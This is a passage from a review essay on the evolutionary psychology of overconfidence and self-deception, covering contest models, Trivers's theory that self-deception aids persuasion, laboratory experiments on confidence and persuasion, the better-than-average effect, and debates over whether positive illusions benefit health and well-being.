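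| | Against an accurate rival | Against an overconfident rival |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate player | 25.0 | 30.0 |
| Overconfident player | 24.8 | 31.3 |

A lone overconfident player among accurate ones does slightly worse than they do. A lone accurate player among overconfident ones also does worse than they do, because two overconfident players waste less effort competing with each other. If selection worked on these gains, it would keep whichever type was already common. This result depends on Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's assumption throughout that each player knows how its rival sees itself.

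Adding more players can reverse the effect on effort. If all players are equally overconfident, a little more overconfidence raises their effort as long as the factor by which they overrate themselves is smaller than the number of rivals each one faces. Each player then thinks they are behind and that extra effort will help them catch up. Six accurate players competing for a prize of 100 spend about 83 in total. If each thinks their effort counts one and a half times as much as it does, they spend about 107, more than the prize is worth. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris also find that overconfidence always draws more players into a contest, even when it makes them work harder once they enter.

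The results depend on what the overconfident player gets wrong. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris discuss an earlier model by Ludwig and colleagues in which this player underestimates how costly effort is. The overconfident player works harder, and its accurate rival works less.

### Evidence from real contests

Overconfidence is common among people who compete. *Are Overconfident Workers More Likely to Win Bonuses or Be Promoted* (2022) cites studies that found it in currency traders, poker and chess players, chief financial officers, marathon runners and freedivers. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris add that high-status lobbyists in Washington tend to overrate their achievements.

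None of this shows that overconfidence helps people win. In laboratory experiments, overconfident participants are more likely to choose competitive tasks, so competitors would be more overconfident than other people even if overconfidence didn't improve their results. The experiments support the prediction that overconfidence leads people to enter contests, but for Johnson and Fowler's model to hold, people must also gain by entering.

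People in laboratory contests also spend far more than the theory predicts for players with accurate beliefs, and sometimes more in total than the prize is worth. Mild overconfidence in a large group could explain this, as could attitudes to risk, which other researchers have proposed as the cause.

The models in which rivals give way to visible confidence depend on people recognising it in each other, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris cite a survey of experienced financial managers and a field experiment with people who run internet businesses. Both groups knew that others tended to be overconfident but did not see it in themselves. In a laboratory experiment by Ludwig and Nafziger, by contrast, most participants thought that other people were unbiased.

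If Johnson and Fowler are right, people should overrate themselves more when the prize is large compared with the cost of failing. Error management theory makes a similar prediction about optimism, but Anneli Jefferson argues that there is evidence against that prediction and that the theory is hard to match to existing data. A better test would vary the prize and the cost of a fight while separately asking players how likely they think they are to win. If higher prizes made players bolder but left their estimates accurate, we could explain their boldness by their weighing the odds, without the false belief that the model assumes.

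People also tend to be loss-averse: a loss matters more to them than an equal gain. Dawson and de Meza, in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, point out that this works against overconfidence, because it makes people less willing to act when overconfidence would make them more willing. If overconfidence evolved to make people claim more prizes, it is odd that selection also left them with a trait that makes them claim fewer. The combination makes more sense if overconfidence benefits people by influencing others.

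## Convincing others by being convinced oneself

In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. On this view, people who overrate themselves benefit mainly from the impression they make, even if their decisions suffer.

The argument begins with the benefits of deception. In *The Hidden Logic of Deception*, Trivers told the journalist Gareth Cook that in some species, a male that looks like a female can get close to a territorial male and fertilise some of the eggs laid in his territory. The territorial male loses offspring, so selection favours animals that notice the trick. Once others are looking out for lies, liars who show no sign of lying do better.

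Suppose a man tells his companions that he is a better hunter than he is. He may hesitate or sound nervous because he has something to hide, unless he believes his own boast. Trivers argued that natural selection should therefore keep some facts out of people's awareness, to conceal "the subtle signs of self-knowledge".

The last step is the weakest, because selection could have produced calmer liars instead. A man who could boast without showing that he was lying would impress his companions as much as one who believed his own boasts, and he would still know which animals he could safely hunt.

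*The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) adds two advantages that a calm liar would lack. Lying takes mental effort, as in Ramírez and Marshall's model of bluffing, because a liar has to keep track of both the truth and the story, while a sincere believer has only one version to remember. Sincerity may also reduce the punishment if the falsehood comes out, because people forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie. Von Hippel and Trivers also extend the theory from particular lies to self-image. People who overrate themselves can show more confidence than they have earned, which brings social benefits.

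### Do liars give themselves away?

Most people are poor at spotting lies, which is a problem for a theory that depends on lie detection. In *Why Don't People Lie More*, students recorded 200 videos, with each student telling the truth about one news event and lying about another. The experimenters paid the students to be convincing and paid online viewers to judge correctly. The students expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones, but viewers did little better than chance at telling them apart.

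Defenders of the theory reply that laboratory experiments make lying unusually easy. Viewers of a short video can't ask questions and don't know the speaker, whereas our ancestors mostly lied to people they lived with. This is a plausible reason to distrust the experiments, but the theory still needs evidence that familiar listeners are better at detecting lies. The students' pessimism about their own lies might also matter, because someone who expects to be caught may not try to deceive at all, while a sincere believer doesn't have that fear.

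### Confidence before an interview

In 2009, McKay and Dennett knew of no direct evidence for Trivers's theory. Several experiments have tested it since. The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele published one of the most careful in 2019. They gave 288 people an intelligence test and put them in groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 if they convinced "employers" in short face-to-face interviews that they had done well. The other half heard nothing about interviews. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, under a payment scheme that made an honest estimate the best choice.

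Exactly half of all participants were in the top two, so accurate estimates would have averaged 50%. People who knew nothing of the interviews averaged 57.8%, and those expecting to be interviewed averaged 62.0%. This difference of 4.2 percentage points is no longer statistically significant if one person is excluded from the uninformed group, who put their chance at only 5% and was outside the top two. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, with averages of 54.4% for the uninformed group and 60.8% for those expecting an interview. In the two experiments together, the effect was about 0.3 standard deviations, which is fairly small.

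People were overconfident even when they had no interview to prepare for. The prospect of persuading someone accounted for about a third of the interviewees' overconfidence in the first experiment and a little over half in the second. A supporter of Trivers could say that the rest is a general habit that also evolved to help persuade others, but the experiments can't confirm or rule that out.

Schwardmann and van der Weele then tested whether confidence persuades. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a ball drawn by a computer. The ball had a three-in-four chance of being black for contestants in the top two, and the same chance of being red for the others. Some contestants therefore got misleading news about their rank by chance, so the experimenters could compare contestants in the same half of the ranking who differed in confidence only because of luck.

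Each contestant met four employers and said a single sentence, giving the percentage chance that they were in the top two. The employers earned more if they judged correctly. Contestants who had seen a black ball got ratings 5.7 points higher than contestants in the same half of the ranking who had seen a red one. The experimenters estimated that each extra point of private confidence raised an employer's rating of the contestant by about 0.32 points.

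Private confidence still helped among contestants who stated the same percentage, so employers must have picked up on something besides the number. This is close to what Trivers predicted. But among contestants with the same private confidence, stating a higher percentage also went with higher ratings, by about as much per point as private confidence did. Exaggeration seems to have worked too, although the experimenters did not vary it at random.

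The overall benefit was small. If expecting an interview adds 4.2 points of confidence and each point adds 0.32 to the rating, self-deception raised these contestants' ratings by about 1.3 percentage points. The larger gap in the second experiment would imply about 2. Natural selection can favor a small advantage that recurs over a lifetime, but only if it exceeds the harm that the false belief does elsewhere, which the experiment did not measure. The contestants who saw a misleading black ball drew a reasonable conclusion from bad evidence rather than deceiving themselves, so their success shows that sincere confidence persuades, whatever its origin.

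In some sessions, employers first took a three-minute lesson in spotting lies. Schwardmann and van der Weele expected contestants' private confidence to influence these employers more, but it had no detectable effect, and the employers seemed to recognise real ability. The result is hard to interpret, though, because very few contestants in those sessions happened to get misleading news.

### How people convince themselves

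People can become overconfident by being selective about what they find out, without telling themselves anything they know to be false. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) tested this in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* by asking 306 people online to write about a fictional man named Mark. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, some participants were told to make Mark seem likable, some to make him seem unlikable, and the rest to convey whatever impression they had formed. Participants earned a bonus if their text was persuasive.

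The participants first watched short videos of Mark and could stop whenever they liked. For some, the early videos showed him recycling or returning a wallet and the later ones showed him harassing women or punching a friend. Others saw the bad behaviour first. Among people paid to write essays that made Mark seem likable, those who saw the good videos first stopped watching sooner. They also came to like him more, and other participants found their essays more convincing. The pattern was reversed for people paid to make him seem unlikable.

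Smith and colleagues conclude that the writers persuaded others by first persuading themselves. But writers who had mostly seen Mark behave well may have been more persuasive because they had better material for a flattering essay and fewer awkward facts to work around, whether or not they believed what they wrote.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, applied the same idea to beliefs about oneself. Participants answered 30 general-knowledge questions. Half of them then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their own score and rank. The other half made the estimates first. Both tasks paid up to $2 for each of two measures of success, so the essay writers had a reason to make their estimates accurate. If they had merely been bluffing in the essay, they should have estimated honestly afterwards.

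The essay writers performed about as well on the test as the others but were more confident about it. When participants could choose ten of their answers to check, those about to write an essay also chose ones that gave them better news. More confident participants were more persuasive. The pattern appeared online and in a laboratory repeat of part of the study, where reviewers earned money for guessing scores correctly.

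Writing the essay could itself explain the higher estimates, since people who spend several minutes arguing that they did well may talk themselves into it. But Schwardmann and van der Weele's participants were overconfident even though they gave their estimates before arguing for anything. Together, the two studies make a reasonably good case that people adjust their beliefs when they can gain from persuading others.

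### Overconfidence and status

Overconfident people also tend to gain status in groups. *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion and colleagues, 2012) reports six studies of this. The first three found the effect both in groups that met briefly and in longer-lasting ones. The fourth looked at how overconfident people behave and why others take that behaviour for competence. Because some of the studies were experiments, the results can't all be due to high status making people overconfident.

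Anderson and colleagues also looked at whether wanting status leads to overconfidence. *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (2026), a replication and extension of their fifth study, again found that people who want status more tend to be more overconfident. That fits the theory, but an association can't show that people become overconfident in order to gain status.

For longer-term evidence, von Hippel and other researchers followed 894 Australian schoolboys across two school years. Boys who overrated their sporting ability became more popular. Those who overrated their intelligence did not, which the researchers thought was perhaps because sport mattered more to teenage boys. Neither kind of overconfidence predicted better mental health or better results in sport or schoolwork. We would expect this pattern if overconfidence helps through its effect on other people,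 although some third trait, such as being outgoing, could make a boy both boastful and popular.

As with the doting parent, the belief can bring the benefit whether it is true or false. In Anderson and colleagues' studies, highly confident people gained status whether or not their ability justified their confidence. But a mediocre person can show that much confidence only through a misbelief or a lie.

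### Losing the use of the truth

A deceiver who believes the lie can't act on the truth. McKay and Dennett take this objection from Ramachandran and Blakeslee and from the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen. If an animal misleads its rivals about where the food is and also misleads itself, it can't find the food either. Trivers himself gave Cook the 2003 Iraq war as an example of this danger. He thought the war's planners had to sell it to the American public, so they avoided preparing for what would follow the capture of Baghdad, because such planning would have drawn attention to the risks.

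Von Hippel and Trivers answer that a mind can hold the truth and the falsehood separately. A person may have an accurate unconscious memory alongside a false conscious one, or act automatically on information they would sincerely deny having. This separation is also their solution to an old puzzle about self-deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception*, philosophers traditionally modelled self-deception on deceiving someone else, which requires the deceiver to know the truth. A self-deceiver would then have to know something and be fooled about it at the same time.

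A person with a divided mind could still use the truth, but it would be harder to say what they believe. If the man who boasts about his hunting avoids dangerous animals, his actions suggest that he knows his limits, and his boast looks more like a sincere manner of speaking than a misbelief. The case that he holds a false belief gets weaker the more he can use the truth.

Overrating oneself may also do less harm than being wrong about food. McKay and Dennett cite Krebs and Denton's version of the theory, which covers only illusions about one's own worth. Someone who slightly overestimates their charm will rarely endanger their survival by doing so, and everyone they meet may treat them a little better.

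### Self-deception with no audience

Van Leeuwen also argued in 2007 that self-deception often happens when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. For example, a person who puts off opening a letter from the bank may have no one to impress. He concluded that self-deception is a by-product of other features of the mind. Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, argued instead that if self-deception without an audience benefits the person directly, that benefit could explain why it evolved, even if it didn't help people deceive others.

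Trivers's supporters can reply that a trait does not need to serve its function on every occasion. If overrating oneself usually helped with persuasion, selection could have made it a habit that people keep up even when they are alone. This reply is consistent with Millikan's account of functions, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because self-deception would support the theory with or without an audience.

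The experiments are more useful here because they changed only the opportunity to persuade. A by-product theorist could still say that the €15 made contestants wish they had done well, and that people tend to believe what they wish. Schwardmann and van der Weele looked for related motives in their second experiment. They found no evidence that participants were enjoying the thought of the prize, easing their guilt about lying or trying to look consistent to the experimenter, but some suggestive evidence that participants wanted to be persuasive. That counts against a simple by-product account. A laboratory study of adults can't settle whether this sensitivity to the opportunity to persuade evolved or people learn it from experience.

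McKay and Dennett report one result that goes directly against the theory. McKay, Novello and Taylor had strangers talk briefly in groups and then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the others in their group. In this game each player gains by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Players could then double the stakes in one of their games, and they were less likely to choose a game with someone who scored high on a self-deception questionnaire. If anything, high scorers apparently seemed less trustworthy.

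The finding was preliminary, and it concerns trust, while most of the opposing evidence concerns ability. People can think a man is highly competent and still not want to share money with him. Self-deception might therefore help in a job interview but hurt in a partnership, which is a narrower benefit than Trivers had in mind.

### The boy who cried wolf

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when a wolf appears. McKay and Dennett use it to explain why systematic falsehood tends to undermine itself. Listeners who can remember and check what they were told learn to discount a source that repeatedly misleads them. McKay and Dennett compare this to harmless species that escape predators by looking like poisonous ones. The mimicry works while the mimics are rare, but once they become common, predators meet too many of them to be put off by their appearance.

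Inflated self-assessment could lose its value once others learn to discount it. Suppose job applicants with a 60% chance of succeeding all say 70%. An employer who learns this will subtract ten points from every claim, so the exaggeration gains them nothing. McKay and Dennett give the example of university grades, where a B+ no longer means what it did some decades ago.

But applicants may still have a reason to exaggerate when employers discount their claims. An applicant who accurately claims a 60% chance will now be taken to have a 50% chance. If employers can only correct for the average applicant, everyone has to exaggerate to avoid being underrated, even though nobody gets ahead by it. Overconfidence could persist among strangers for this reason. An employer who knows each applicant's record can correct for each one separately, so honest applicants are no longer underrated.

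The amount of checking needed to remove the benefit depends on what happens to people who are caught. The threshold for unequal errors applies here too. If g is the gain from being believed and L is the loss from being found out, inflated confidence is worthwhile on average when the chance that someone checks is below g / (g + L). That limit is 10% if the loss is nine times the gain, but rises to 25% if listeners are lenient towards sincere mistakes and the loss is only three times the gain. So if von Hippel and Trivers are right about reduced punishment, sincere overconfidence could survive in places where lying would not.

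Inflated confidence should work best where checking is rare, slow or difficult, as it can be with a stranger's job application or a chatbot's answer to an unfamiliar question. *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, by Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, notes that group members in the early status studies were unlikely to discover how able anyone really was. The researchers therefore ran further studies in which people did find out. Group members still had a positive view of those who proved to be overconfident.

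The findings on schoolboys also support this. Classmates had two years to see who was good at sport, which is easy to judge, yet the boys who overrated themselves still became more popular. Exposure may do less damage than the fable suggests, at least when the claims are about oneself and nobody has lost much by believing them. The villagers have reason to resent the boy because they ran up a hill for nothing, but a teammate who overrates his own football may do his friends no harm. The psychologist Hugo Mercier told Scientific American, though, that he expects overconfidence to backfire in the long run, and two school years may be too short a time to show that.

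Some listeners may also prefer not to correct the speaker. *Benign folie à deux* (2010), a reply to McKay and Dennett, argues that other people help to create and maintain positive illusions. Friends who encourage each other's flattering opinions are in a good position to check those opinions but have little reason to.

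## Whether positive illusions exist and do people good

A flattering view of oneself might also help a person who has no rival to scare off and nobody to persuade. The psychologist Shelley Taylor came to this idea by studying women with breast cancer. In *Positive Illusions*, Taylor (2011) recalls that serious illness tends to damage people's beliefs about themselves, their control over events and their future, and that patients' efforts to cope centred on the same three things. She and her colleague Jonathon Brown then looked for similar beliefs in healthy people.

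In *Illusion and Well-Being*, Taylor and Brown (1988) concluded that most people overrate themselves, exaggerate their control over events and expect their own futures to be better than other people's. For example, people feel they have more control over dice when they throw them themselves, and most think they are less likely than their peers to fall ill or have trouble finding a job. Taylor and Brown argued that these illusions make people happier, more caring and more productive, and that people with low self-esteem or moderate depression tend to see themselves more accurately. This challenged psychologists' long-held view that seeing reality accurately is part of mental health.

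McKay and Dennett kept only positive illusions as a candidate for adaptive misbelief. Researchers dispute whether people are really wrong about themselves and whether being wrong leads to more surviving descendants.

### Do most people overrate themselves?

Much of the evidence comes from surveys in which people compare themselves with others. In the 1970s, about a million American students rated themselves when they took a college entrance test. 60% of them thought they were above average in athletic ability, 70% in leadership and 85% in getting along with others. At the University of Nebraska, 94% of teaching staff considered themselves above-average teachers. Psychologists call this the better-than-average effect. Taylor and Brown thought it had to involve error, because it is "logically impossible" for most people to be better than average.

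*The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 291 samples totalling more than 950,000 participants. People rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above the average person, a large effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 78% of people put themselves above average. The effect was larger for personality traits than for abilities, and there was little sign that journals' preference for positive results had inflated it.

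Most people can be better than average if a few are very bad. If nine drivers have no accidents and a tenth has ten, the average is one accident each, and nine of the ten drivers are better than that. Cokely and Feltz, in *Adaptive diversity and misbelief*, point out that a very small number of drivers cause most accidents. McKay and Dennett replied that people also overrate themselves on traits that follow a bell curve. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking people what percentage of others they outrank, since only half of a group can be in its top half. When Ola Svenson did this with American and Swedish students in 1981, more than half still placed their driving in the top half.

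Even then, the students may not have made a mistake. In *Apparent Overconfidence*, Benoît and Dubra (2011) showed that most people can rank themselves above average while reasoning correctly from what they know. In *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) give the example of a population with equal numbers of good, middling and bad drivers. Over a certain period, bad drivers have an 80% chance of causing an accident, middling drivers have a 40% chance, and good drivers never cause one. At first, nobody knows which kind of driver they are.

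Suppose there are 300 drivers, 100 each of bad, middling and good. After some period, 180 have a clean record: 20 bad drivers, 60 middling drivers and all 100 good drivers. Anyone with a clean record should put their chance of being a good driver at 100 in 180, or about 56%. So 60% of all drivers correctly conclude that they are probably in the best third. Eighty of these 180 drivers are not in the best third. If they tell a survey that they are better than most drivers, they are mistaken, but sound reasoning from limited evidence will sometimes produce such errors.

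The same reasoning shows what would count as a real mistake. Suppose a fraction x of people each think they have at least a probability q of being in the top fraction y. If their estimates are sound, then on average at least q × x of the whole group will be in the top y. That is possible only if

q × x ≤ y

Up to 98% of people could reasonably think that they had a 51% chance of being in the top half, because 98% × 51% is just under 50%. In Svenson's study, 82.5% of the American students placed themselves in the top 30% of drivers. If they all meant that they had at least an even chance of being there, some of them must have been overrating themselves, because 82.5% × 50% is about 41%, which is more than 30%. But it is unclear what they meant, and they had nothing to gain by answering carefully.

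Benoît and colleagues showed 129 volunteers a sample of an easy quiz and let them choose between two bets. One paid $10 if they scored in the top 30%, and the other gave them an even chance of the same prize by drawing a poker chip. Anyone who prefers to bet on the quiz presumably thinks they have a better than even chance of reaching the top 30%, so if everyone reasoned soundly, at most 60% of the group would make that choice. In this experiment and a second one, the researchers found that people did overrate their rank, although some of the tests did not detect it.

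The result is not very secure. *A Proper Test of Overconfidence* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2008) reported no overconfidence among the same 129 people when they relied on the rule above. The later version also compared people's bets with their actual scores. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015) add that their results rule out sound reasoning only assuming people care about nothing but money. Someone who enjoys betting on their own ability might choose the quiz without overrating their chances. Of four other experiments that Benoît and colleagues consider proper tests, two found that people overrated their rank and two did not.

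Researchers can also compare people's ratings of themselves with observers' ratings. Taylor and Brown cite an experiment in which students did a group task while observers rated how friendly, warm and assertive each student was. The students rated themselves higher than the observers did. But the observers had seen them only briefly, and people with little evidence tend to give ratings closer to the middle.

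The flattering ratings seem sincere. Taylor and Brown note that people rate themselves just as favourably in private as in public, and that they answer too quickly to be making something up. So some people probably do hold false beliefs about how they compare with others, but we can't work out how many from the survey percentages.

### Hope that makes people try

People can benefit from falsely believing they will succeed if the belief gets them to attempt something worthwhile. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole worked out when such a belief would help a person with weak willpower.

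The person has to decide whether to start a task. The effort costs c now, and success will bring a benefit V later. If the chance of success is θ, the task is worth doing when θ × V is greater than c. But people give extra weight to the present, so when the time comes to start, the person multiplies the later benefit by β (beta), a number below 1. They start only if

β × θ × V > c

Suppose that success at a task is worth V = 10, the effort is c = 4, and a person multiplies anything in the future by β = 0.6. If the chance of success is 50%, the task brings in 5 on average for an effort of 4, a gain of 1. The week before, the person intends to do it, because the effort and the benefit are both in the future and are discounted equally. On the day, the effort is immediate but the benefit feels like only 3, so they put it off. If they wrongly believed that the chance of success was 70%, the benefit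 would feel like 4.2, so they would start and gain 1 on average.

The same belief can also do harm. If the true chance of success is 30%, the task brings in only 3 on average, and a person who knows this will skip it. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% will start it and lose 1 on average. With these numbers, a person who always believes the chance is 70% comes out ahead only if they meet more tasks of the first kind than of the second.

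The amount of exaggeration that helps depends on how impatient the person is. In the example, an accurate person starts only when the chance of success is above two thirds, although the task is worthwhile whenever it is above 40%. Dividing the true chance by β would correct for the impatience exactly, because a 40% chance would then seem like a two-thirds chance. Exaggerating more than that leads to wasted effort, and a person who isn't impatient gains nothing from exaggerating.

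The psychologist Roy Baumeister similarly proposed in 1989 that there is an "optimal margin of illusion". Taylor and Brown also accept a limit. According to a summary by the Stanford Center on Longevity, they think that very unrealistic illusions, such as the belief that one can make the sun rise, can harm mental health.

For a positive illusion to help, the person also has to keep believing it. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people protect their confidence by forgetting bad news about their abilities, but they know that they tend to do this. Someone who can't remember any failures therefore can't be sure that there were none. If people fully allow for this forgetting, they end up no more confident than before. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that positive thinking can make people better off but can also be self-defeating.

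A deadline or a promise to a friend would get the same person started without a false belief. Natural selection could also have made people less impatient, which is a version of Millikan's question about motivation.

Taylor and Brown collected a good deal of evidence that people who think well of themselves or expect to succeed try harder and work longer at tasks. Diener and Dweck compared children who felt able to master a task with children who felt helpless, including some who had performed equally well. After a failure, the confident children concentrated on ways to overcome it and hardly seemed to realise that they had failed.

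Most of these studies measured confidence but not whether it was justified. A child who expects to do better next time may well be right. Taylor and Brown also cite work by Burger in which people with a strong desire for control persisted longer at a hard task. They also set more realistic goals than others did, so an illusion can't explain their persistence.

Trying harder isn't always useful. Taylor and Brown mention evidence that people with high self-esteem are especially likely to keep working on unsolvable problems. Other studies suggest that people with high self-esteem are quicker to stop when they have the opportunity. Taylor and Brown thought the question needed more research.

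McKay and Dennett think the most compelling evidence about behaviour comes from people's views of those they love. In one set of findings, 95% of people rated their partner above the average partner in intelligence, attractiveness, warmth and sense of humour. Such a view could help keep a couple together while their children are young. Parents who overrated their children also found parenthood more satisfying.

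But parents can be satisfied without caring well for their children, and those with an easy child have good reason both to enjoy parenthood and to rate the child highly. One commentator, Vladimir Konečni, suggested that parents who abuse their children might think just as highly of them. McKay and Dennett agreed that evidence of this would undermine their argument, but doubted that anyone would find it.

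### Hope and survival

A false hope might also protect a person's health directly, without changing what they do. McKay and Dennett rely on a 1994 study by Reed and colleagues of gay men who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier. The researchers collected the data in the late 1980s, when few people with AIDS lived long, and two thirds of the men died before the study ended. A questionnaire measured how far each man had accepted that he would die. For example, agreeing with "I refuse to believe that this problem has happened" lowered his score.

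Men with high scores for acceptance typically died nine months earlier than men with low scores. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, time since diagnosis, number of symptoms and self-rated health. In a later study by Reed and colleagues, people with HIV who had unrealistically positive views of their likely illness also got worse more slowly.

The study doesn't show that denial kept the men alive, though nine months was a long time for men who were so ill. It was small and observational. A man may accept his death because he can tell that he is getting worse, in ways that a count of symptoms misses. Low acceptance is also not quite the same as a false belief, since a man may refuse to dwell on dying and still estimate realistically, if asked, how long he is likely to live.

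Taylor and other researchers suggested that positive illusions protect health by reducing stress. When a person faces a threat, the body releases hormones such as cortisol, which help it fight or run away. This response can damage health if it lasts too long or happens too often. In 2003, Taylor and colleagues reported that healthy adults with self-flattering beliefs had lower cortisol levels at rest. Their hearts and circulation also reacted less to stress and recovered faster.

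Hope could plausibly affect the body this way, but the influence could also run the other way, since people whose bodies react calmly to stress may find it easier to think well of themselves. Even if the beliefs do lower cortisol, the study did not find that they lengthened life.

Millikan's question arises here too, since selection could have just weakened the stress response. McKay and Dennett accept that if only the nervous system and hormones were involved, there would be no reason to speak of misbelief. They speak of it because people also express these hopes in questionnaires. They think selection may have been able to calm the body only by misleading the whole person, but nobody has shown this.

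McKay and Dennett's explanation of placebos, or sham treatments, raises another difficulty. They follow the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who argues that fighting an illness uses up a lot of the body's resources, so the body does better to save some until there are signs that help has arrived, such as a doctor. A sham pill sets off the full response by mistake, much as an artificial sweetener exploits a taste that evolved for sugar. Selection favoured the response because such signs were usually reliable, so McKay and Dennett class false faith in a placebo as a by-product.

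A dying patient's unfounded hope could work in the same way. McKay and Dennett raise this possibility and answer it by arguing that the men in Reed's study really were too optimistic. But even if the men's hopes were false, it doesn't follow that selection favoured false hopes, since a system that evolved to respond to well-founded hope might respond to any hope.

McKay and Dennett cited a finding that women who coped with breast cancer through denial were more likely to stay free of it. In *Adaptive misbeliefs are pervasive, but the case for positive illusions is weak*, Wilson and Lynn (2010) found it hard to see how denial could help if it discouraged women from getting treatment. They also cited a larger, more recent study, which ran for nine years and included more than a thousand patients with advanced head and neck cancer. Hopeful patients were no more likely to live longer than those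 who felt they were losing hope.

The cancer study measured hope in general, and some of the hopeful patients may have had good reason for it, so the study did not directly test false hope. But it was large, and any strong effect of hope on survival should have shown up in the results.

Selection favors longer survival only if it also leads to more descendants. AIDS is too recent for selection to have shaped how people respond to it, so the studies of AIDS patients could at most show a general effect of hope on illness. That effect could have evolved only if it helped people who could still have children or care for the ones they had. None of these studies examined whether it did.

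### High opinions and inflated ones

Taylor and Brown report that people with high self-esteem, a sense of control and hopes for the future are more likely to say that they are happy. This doesn't establish whether happy people are wrong about themselves, because some of them may have a lot to be pleased about. The evidence also doesn't cover how many descendants they have.

Good moods could also cause illusions, and the influence probably runs in both directions. Taylor and Brown cite an experiment in which people judged their control over events more realistically after researchers put them in a bad mood. In another, researchers led some participants to credit themselves for success and blame the task for failure, and these participants felt better afterwards.

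In 1994, the psychologists Randall Colvin and Jack Block published a critique of Taylor and Brown's claim. Taylor and Brown (1994) replied in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited* that their critics had concentrated on just three pages of the original article, which were about how common illusions are, and that the evidence that illusions do people good came in the next section. This is a fair description, but the later section deals largely with high self-esteem, confidence and optimism. Most of its studies didn't check whether the confident people were mistaken.

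Zell and colleagues found that people who placed themselves further above average had higher self-esteem (r = 0.34) and were more satisfied with their lives (r = 0.33). Differences in how people ranked themselves could account for about a ninth of the differences in life satisfaction. But people can rank themselves highly because they do have good qualities. The correlation with self-esteem also exists partly because both questionnaires measure how good people think they are.

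Researchers therefore often measure inflation by subtracting a person's test score from their self-rating. This can mislead them too. Suppose that happiness depends only on how highly people rate themselves, and consider four people:

| Test score | Self-rating | Inflation | Happy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | +10 | No |
| 60 | 50 | −10 | No |
| 40 | 70 | +30 | Yes |
| 60 | 70 | +10 | Yes |

The happy pair overrate themselves by 20 points on average and the unhappy pair by none, but this doesn't show that overrating themselves makes people happy. The two happy people are equally happy, although one's self-rating is three times as far from the truth as the other's. To find out whether overrating itself helps, researchers have to compare people who rate themselves equally highly but differ in ability.

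Humberg and colleagues (2019) tested these possibilities against each other in *Is Accurate, Positive, or Inflated Self-Perception Most Advantageous for Psychological Adjustment?*. They used data from five studies in which people rated their own reasoning ability or vocabulary and also took a test. For most measures of adjustment, the best predictor was how highly people rated themselves. Inflation had some effects of its own, but the studies gave little support to the idea that people do best with a slightly exaggerated view of themselves, or with an accurate one.

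This is a problem for the view that illusions help because they are false, but McKay and Dennett never claimed that. The studies also can't establish whether the high opinion causes the good adjustment.

In a meta-analysis, Dufner (2018) found that self-enhancement, an overly positive view of oneself, went with better personal adjustment but had mixed effects on relationships. Self-enhancers made a good impression on strangers, but people who had known them for a long time valued them no more than they valued other people. People who exaggerated qualities such as competence and drive seemed more capable to those who knew them, but also less warm. The good first impression fits the interview experiments on persuasion, and its disappearance fits Mercier's doubts about long-run benefits.

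### Objections to positive illusions as adaptive misbeliefs

Wilson and Lynn agreed with McKay and Dennett that adaptive misbeliefs exist, and thought McKay and Dennett greatly underestimated how common they are. But they considered positive illusions a poor example. Besides the research on cancer, they cited a review based on a search of more than 15,000 studies of self-esteem, which found that high self-esteem had little to do with success in relationships and no consistent connection with drinking, drug use or smoking. Bullies often have inflated opinions of themselves, and aggressive children overestimate their own popularity more than other children do.

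McKay and Dennett replied that they had never claimed that unlimited self-esteem was good for people. They also pointed out that high self-esteem takes several forms, and that people who speak well of themselves but have unconscious doubts tend to be more narcissistic than people whose self-esteem is high at both levels. McKay and Dennett therefore predicted that a helpful illusion should be both conscious and unconscious. Von Hippel and Trivers, by contrast, suggested that self-deceivers may benefit from keeping an accurate unconscious memory, so it should be possible to test the two ideas against each other.

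Other commentators doubted that positive illusions are false beliefs. The philosopher Owen Flanagan argued that a tennis player who believes she can win has made no mistake, even if she loses. McKay and Dennett answered that competitors often believe that they will win, and when both players believe this, one of them is wrong. The philosopher Keith Frankish suggested that people may choose to act on a hopeful view without quite believing it, which would make the illusion an action policy. He outlined an experiment to test this, and McKay and Dennett thought it was worth doing.

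Commentators also disagreed about whether people everywhere have positive illusions. Brown wrote that they do, but several others noted that the evidence is more reliable for Western societies. Zell and colleagues later found a smaller better-than-average effect among East Asians than among European Americans, especially for individualistic traits. McKay and Dennett had already argued that such differences don't refute their view, because culture may evolve together with genes and produce local varieties of misbelief. They may be right, but this makes their theory harder to test unless it can also predict which cultures will have which illusions.

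Justin Kruger and colleagues pointed out that people also have many unrealistically negative views of themselves. McKay and Dennett answered that selection could favour pessimism in some areas of life and optimism in others, as error management theory implies. To test this, researchers would need to predict the direction of each error before measuring it, because otherwise they could explain any pattern of optimism and pessimism afterwards.

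In *On the adaptive advantage of always being right*, Gjersoe and Hood (2009) supported the idea of adaptive illusions with an example from childhood. Children who have just formed a theory about how something works tend to overestimate how widely it applies, and this may help them learn. McKay and Dennett thought that adults who cling to their first idea might be showing a remnant of that habit that is no longer useful.

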